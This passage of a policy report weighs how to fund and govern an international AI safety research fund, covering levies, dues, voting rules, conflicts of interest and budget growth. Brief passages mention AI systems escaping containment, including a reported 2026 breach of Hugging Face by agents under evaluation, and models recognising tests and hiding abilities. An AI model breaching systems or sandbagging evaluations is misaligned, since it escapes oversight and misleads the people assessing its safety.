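Borrowing is worth its cost if early research is much more valuable than later research, as it is in Gan's model of an 18-month surge in AI progress. It suits large purchases, such as secure testing centres, better than research grants, because a new fund could not quickly find enough good researchers to use $13.6 billion. Borrowing would leave less money for unforeseen dangers later.

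The legal pledges may be more valuable than the early cash. A new government can easily cut a voluntary contribution, but breaking a promise to bondholders could damage its reputation as a borrower. But few governments will bind their successors for 20 years. The United States, where Congress normally approves spending one year at a time, is not an IFFIm donor.

### Gifts from companies and foundations

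Gifts don't require a treaty, and people who have become rich from AI could give very large ones. In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, committed $25 billion to health research and "AI resilience". It did not say how much would go to each or when. A tenth of the $25 billion, spread over ten years, would be $250 million a year, more than twice the total grants for AI safety research in the 2024 count.

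Gifts are also the least dependable income. Much of this wealth is in AI company shares, so a crash could cut donations just as companies were cutting their own safety teams. Donors' interests can change, and companies are more likely to give while they fear regulation or a compulsory levy. A fund that tests AI models would also have trouble appearing neutral if the models' developers paid for most of the tests. Gifts could pay for a fund's first few years, but they are a poor basis for promising decade-long grants.

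### Which methods could raise tens of billions

The table ranks the methods by how much they could plausibly raise. The levy estimates use current sales, while the others are judgements based on what similar bodies have raised.

| Method | Plausible yield a year | Reliability | Political cost | Whose agreement it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% levy on AI chips and equipment | About $20 billion | Medium, since it follows chip sales | Very high | The United States |
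| Dues backed by penalties | $10 billion or more | High while the club holds together | Very high | The United States and its main trading partners |
| Ordinary assessed contributions | $1–10 billion | High unless a large member stops paying | Medium | Most states, including the United States and China for the higher figure |
| Threshold treaty or matching pledges | $1–5 billion | Medium | Medium | Perhaps 10 to 20 rich states |
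| 1% levy without the United States | About $1 billion | Medium | Medium | China, the European Union and other countries with many data centres |
| Gifts | $0.1–1 billion | Low | Low | No state |
| Borrowing | No new money | High once states have signed | Low to medium | Any states willing to make long pledges |

Only a levy that the United States collects, or dues backed by strong penalties, could plausibly raise tens of billions of dollars a year. With ordinary dues set on the UN scale, a $30 billion budget would cost the United States $6.6 billion and China $6 billion. Both could afford this, but nothing in the UN's history suggests that they would agree to pay that much for a single purpose or keep paying after a quarrel.

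A levy would not need unanimous consent, because the United States could collect it alone. Foreign buyers would bear part of the cost. Congress might be more willing if half the money stayed with American universities and institutes. A 5% levy would then still send about $10 billion a year abroad. But if the United States can raise $20 billion a year by itself, it may see no reason to share it.

Without the United States, a fund could combine dues from 15 or 20 countries, a small levy and donations. That might raise $2 billion to $5 billion a year, far below Jones's figures but many times what all grant-makers gave to AI safety research in 2024. The members could also set the levy at 1% in their laws and agree to raise it to 5% if the United States joined. A later American government would then have a working fund to join and a reason to enlarge it.

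## How the body would have to decide and spend

Suppose 20 countries have agreed to pay a total of $2 billion a year for AI safety research. They could build one international laboratory or give grants to teams in universities, companies and national institutes.

### A laboratory or a fund

Supporters of a laboratory often call it a "CERN for AI". Chatham House traces CERN to the years after the Second World War, when scientists including Niels Bohr lobbied European governments for a joint particle physics laboratory. In *Prioritizing International AI Research*, Frazier argues that an international body would suit research on AI risks better than a national one. He also examines the unique conditions that produced CERN. Its members wanted machines that few of them could afford alone, and its discoveries had little commercial value. AI companies already own the machines and profit from what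 they learn.

Some of the proposed laboratories would build frontier models as well as study them. Scholefield and colleagues describe a plan for a Joint AI Safety Laboratory that would be the only body allowed to train models using more than 10²³ computing operations. By Belfield's figures, OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took 200 times as many, so the laboratory would have to replace much of the industry. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* would confine only "very high-risk" AI to a joint laboratory. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) want the two rivals to back one laboratory together, while Belfield explores a project led by the United States and its allies.

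Belfield expected frontier training to need hundreds of billions of dollars in investment by 2030. A body with $2 billion a year could afford only something like the AI Safety Project that Ho and colleagues outlined, which would study models that companies have built.

A grant fund could start even sooner. Britain's Alignment Project chose its first 60 grant winners within a year of opening. By contrast, CERN's first accelerator began operating in 1957, four years after governments signed the founding convention. ITER's members signed their agreement in 2006, and the reactor has not run yet. An AI laboratory would be easier to build than either, but governments would first have to agree where to put it.

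Ho and colleagues worried that their Project would take safety researchers away from the companies developing frontier models. Researchers may do better work close to the systems they are trying to make safe, and the companies need staff who understand the dangers. Ho and colleagues suggested that researchers could hold posts at both, but a researcher who is also paid by a company has a conflict of interest when she assesses its models. A fund avoids much of this problem because the people it supports can stay where they are, although it would still compete for a small number of experts.

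Their other reservation was about access to models. A visiting researcher could copy a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), train an imitation on its answers, or learn enough about its design to rebuild it. Ho and colleagues thought the Project could reduce this risk by restricting membership and limiting what each researcher could see. People who develop tests often only need to send a model questions. Interpretability researchers need the weights, but not necessarily those of the newest model. A laboratory would make access easier to arrange, since a company would negotiate one agreement with it instead of 60 with separate grant winners.

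One site is also easier to guard than 60, though a site that held several companies' models would attract more thieves. Belfield cites a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND, on which no AI company had reached the third level in 2024. A company at that level could probably stop criminal gangs or a dishonest employee. A laboratory would also have to stop AI systems from getting out. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to the UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026).

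Governments would probably find a fund easier to accept than an international laboratory. The Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper, quotes an American representative's objection to the UN's scientific panel: "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes may influence. Her government would find a laboratory holding American models much harder to accept than a panel that writes reports. A fund would hold no models, and American universities could win its grants.

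The countries should therefore start with a fund. Besides grants, it could pay for one or two secure testing centres where grant winners could study closed models. These centres could be at national institutes that companies already trust.

### Votes

The founding treaty has to specify whether countries get equal votes or votes based on how much they contribute. If each state has one vote, countries that pay very little can decide how to spend other countries' money, and the large contributors may leave. If votes depend on contributions, a few rich countries control the decisions, and the others have little reason to trust the results.

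The Global Environment Facility combines the two systems. When its members cannot reach consensus, a decision needs the support of 60% of the member countries and of donors who have given 60% of the money. Under this rule, if the body set dues on the UN's scale, the United States (22%) and China (20%) could block a decision together but not separately. If dues also depended on computing power, as in the half-and-half formula, the United States would pay 48.5% and could block any decision alone. The treaty could prevent this by capping each member's voting share at 25%, whatever it paid.

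Members should vote on the total budget, the broad priorities and the rules, and leave individual grants to a committee. Even this division would be controversial. According to Oweke's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, developing countries wanted governments to give the scientific panel some guidance and have more say in nominating its experts. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Unable to agree on detailed principles, governments adopted a vague resolution and left the panel to work out its own procedures. They are unlikely to let a fund do the same, because they will want to know who controls the money before they pay.

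### Choosing projects

Scientists should judge the proposals, but many of the best-qualified ones work for AI companies. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) recommended allowing at most three experts with industry ties in each of the panel's working groups and giving companies a separate advisory council. A fund could use the same arrangement. Companies could then warn reviewers that an idea had already failed in their laboratories, without having much say in who got the money.

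A large fund could also make research too uniform. In a paper on which information the UK and US AISIs should share with an international network of safety institutes, Thurnherr (2025) warns that too much sharing could produce a "monoculture" in which everyone relies on the same methods. Reviewers who all favour the same approach could have a similar effect. The fund should sometimes pay two teams to work on the same problem in different ways, even if that looks like duplication.

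Each contributor will also want some of its money spent at home. The European Space Agency follows a principle of "fair return", placing contracts in each member country roughly in proportion to what that country pays. The European Research Council, by contrast, has no national quotas and chooses proposals on scientific quality alone.

Suppose two countries each pay for half of a fund's ten equally priced grants. The ten best proposals would each bring $5 of benefits per dollar, but eight of them come from the first country. The second country's next three proposals would each bring only $2 per dollar. If reviewers choose on quality, the average benefit is $5 per dollar. If each country must receive five grants, the average falls to $4.10, so fair return reduces the benefits by 18%. But if the second country would leave without fair return, choosing on quality would mean the fund could afford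 only five grants, and the benefits would fall by half.

A weaker promise might keep the second country in at a lower cost. The treaty could guarantee that each member gets back half of its contributions over ten years, and count training places and equipment contracts towards that half. Most research grants could then go to the best proposals. The United States would get some of its money back even without a guarantee, because many grant winners would rent computing power from American companies.

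### Dangerous results and closed models

The fund should publish its results unless they would help attackers more than defenders. NTI's *Guidance for Assessing Biosecurity and Biosafety Risks*, written for funders of biological research, recommends checking proposals for dangerous information only after reviewers have shortlisted them for scientific merit. In the Alignment Project's first round, that would have meant checking 101 proposals instead of more than 800. The fund would also have to check the results before publication, because nobody knows beforehand exactly what an experiment will find.

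Thurnherr's proposals for national institutes suggest which information to share and which to withhold. She would share testing standards and definitions of incidents with the whole network. Detailed testing methods need a case-by-case decision, because they can teach an attacker how to bring out a model's dangerous abilities. Test results also need a case-by-case decision once the developer has released the model, but before then she would normally withhold them. She would also withhold the model's weights and detailed reports of cyberattacks on its developer, though an institute might share some of this information with a close ally.

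Members of a fund may not accept such secrecy. A government that helped pay for a study of how chatbots could assist a bioterrorist will expect to read it, but the study will probably leak if every member government gets a copy. The treaty could entitle members to know each project's purpose and cost, but not to see every result. Developers of the affected models would get the full findings and perhaps 90 days to fix the problems before the fund published a summary.

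Companies' promises are not enough to secure access to closed models. Thurnherr points out that companies may withhold information from an institute that shares their secrets too widely, unless the law obliges them to provide it. A fund cannot impose that obligation itself, but its member countries can. They could agree to allow sales of frontier models only if approved testers could examine them. The EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission demand access to general-purpose models to evaluate them. A developer might ignore one small country's demand, but it would lose far more by leaving 20 markets at once.

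### Independence from donors

The UN's scientific panel started without a budget. When a journalist asked Guterres how an organisation with no money would support it, he replied that there would be "a lot of possibilities of finding funding", according to a UN transcript. The governments of Germany, Japan and Spain later funded the panel, as did the Omidyar Network Fund, whose money comes from the technology industry. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) objected in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel's first report did not disclose the size or conditions of each donation, or the members' interests. They did not consider this evidence that donors had influenced the panel.

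On 21 September 2026 the panel published a brief about the breach at Hugging Face. Four days later the British news outlet Byline Times published an investigation into the panel's links with people who had funded OpenAI and Anthropic. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed companies it assessed, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. UN policy already required panel members to disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict, according to the UN's *FAQ* on the panel. The UN does not review or approve their findings, according to the same document.

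Ties to donors do not prove bias. The panel's brief concluded that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked, a finding unfavourable to OpenAI. But when members disclose their interests only to the UN, the public cannot judge whether those interests matter, and a critic can use a tie that was not made public to dismiss sound findings.

A fund would attract more suspicion than the panel because its reviewers would hand out money. The IPCC's *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2024) is meant to avoid conflicts that might lead a reasonable person to discount the organisation's work. By that standard, a reviewer who owned shares in an AI company should not vote on a grant to test its models, even if she were honest. Tucker and colleagues recommend publishing each member's interests, having a standing committee enforce rules on when members must step aside, and pooling donations so that no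 donor pays for a particular piece of work.

A complete ban on people with industry ties would be too strict for such a small field. Oweke notes that four of the panel's 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. If a reviewer steps aside from one decision, the fund can still use her knowledge in others.

Governments have interests too. UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reports that Ukraine objected to Russia's nominee, citing his links with Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. A fund could at least bar reviewers from judging proposals from their own countries.

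The source of the money also affects independence. A company that gives voluntarily can threaten to stop if it dislikes a test result, but it cannot lawfully refuse to pay a levy. Governments could still withhold the levy's proceeds, so the fund should keep enough in reserve to finish paying the grants it has promised.

### Would others spend less?

A fund would add less to the world's research if governments and companies responded by cutting their own safety budgets, which economists call crowding out. Crowding out is hard to measure because a growing danger can lead everyone to spend more at once, which hides the effect. Economists therefore look for changes in funding whose cause is unrelated to the danger, or compare applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one.

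International aid is the closest comparison for governments. In *Public Financing of Health in Developing Countries* (2010), Lu and colleagues estimated that each dollar of health aid to a government led it to spend between 43 cents and $1.14 less of its own money on health. Aid to non-governmental organisations had the opposite effect. Other researchers later questioned the result because the data were poor and a few unusual figures strongly influenced it. The estimated displacement in NATO is much smaller.

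Grants can also displace donations when charities respond by fundraising less. Andreoni and Payne (2011), in *Is Crowding Out Due Entirely to Fundraising?*, found that American charities lost about 75 cents in donations for each dollar of government grants, mostly for this reason. A non-profit laboratory with a large international grant might also cut back its fundraising.

Public money for research can also attract private money. In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen studied research spending in rich countries using changes in defence budgets, which depend largely on military needs. When government funding for an industry's research rose by 10%, companies' own research spending rose by 5% to 6%. Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, compared winners and near-winners of American energy research grants and found that an early grant roughly doubled a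 small firm's chance of attracting venture capital. But these companies could hope to sell what they invented. Companies have less reason to add their own money to research on catastrophic risks, and may leave others to pay for it.

A treaty could require members to keep their own safety spending at or above its average for the previous three years, and the fund could set the same condition for companies that apply for grants. Members and companies could evade the rule by relabelling other work as safety research, so auditors would need a common definition of safety research.

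### Adjusting the budget

The fund should start below the best estimate of the right level, because spending too much can reduce net benefits more than spending too little. In the 23-country example, where the right level is $100 billion, spending half as much reduces net benefits by about $19 billion, while spending twice as much reduces them by about $31 billion. A new fund also needs time to find good projects and learn which ones work.

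To decide whether to grow, the body needs to know what its last dollars achieved, because the average grant can be excellent even when the weakest ones are a waste. Suppose reviewers rate 80 proposals about equally good, but the body can fund only 40 of them, at $600,000 each. It could choose the 40 by lottery and follow all 80 teams. Two years later, 24 funded teams have produced a safeguard or test that others use, and so have 16 unfunded teams, which found money elsewhere. The grants therefore produced eight extra results for $24 million, or $3 million each.

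This comparison accounts for displaced funding among the applicants, but not for cuts that governments or companies make elsewhere. It can also miss benefits to unfunded teams that learn from the funded ones.

The members would agree in advance what an extra result was worth. If they chose $4 million, the fund would be buying results for less than their value, and its budget should rise. A simple rule would be to raise the budget by 50% after each two-year review if results cost less than the agreed value, and cut it by 25% if they cost more. A fund that began with $2 billion a year and got an increase at every review would reach about $10 billion a year after eight years. Members would not have to renegotiate the budget each time, but they could stop an increase by a two-thirds vote. They would probably also insist on a ceiling, since few parliaments would accept an open-ended bill.

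In principle, the rule moves spending towards the socially right level, because it stops increases when the last dollar buys about a dollar of benefits. Whether it does so in practice depends on the value governments choose and on what counts as a result. The fund could use several indicators, all of which have weaknesses.

| Indicator | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Hours that expert attackers need to defeat a safeguard | Developers may prepare for the testers' usual methods |
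| Number of frontier developers using a funded method | Some may use it in name only, or would have used it anyway |
| Models' scores on tests of dangerous abilities | A small change in the wording of questions can change the score |
| Serious incidents per million users | Better reporting can make the number rise, and catastrophes are too rare to appear |
| Share of findings that other teams can reproduce | A finding can be reliable but unimportant |

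The body would need to interpret test scores with particular care. Scholefield and colleagues cite Righetti's argument that a model is probably safe in a given respect if it fails a test for that dangerous ability, but may not be dangerous even if it passes. For example, a model that answers biology questions well may be little help to a novice trying to make a weapon. A failure is less reassuring if the model can recognise the test and hide what it can do.

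The rule could also stop growth too early. If some research works only on a large scale, a series of small grants may achieve little and make further spending look useless. The fund should occasionally try one large project before concluding that more spending wouldn't help.

A budget tied to two-year results would also favour quick, measurable improvements over research on systems that do not exist yet. The members could reserve a fifth of the money for long-term work and have outside scientists judge every five years whether the ideas still looked promising. The size of that share would be a political choice, because no indicator can measure how many future catastrophes the research has prevented.
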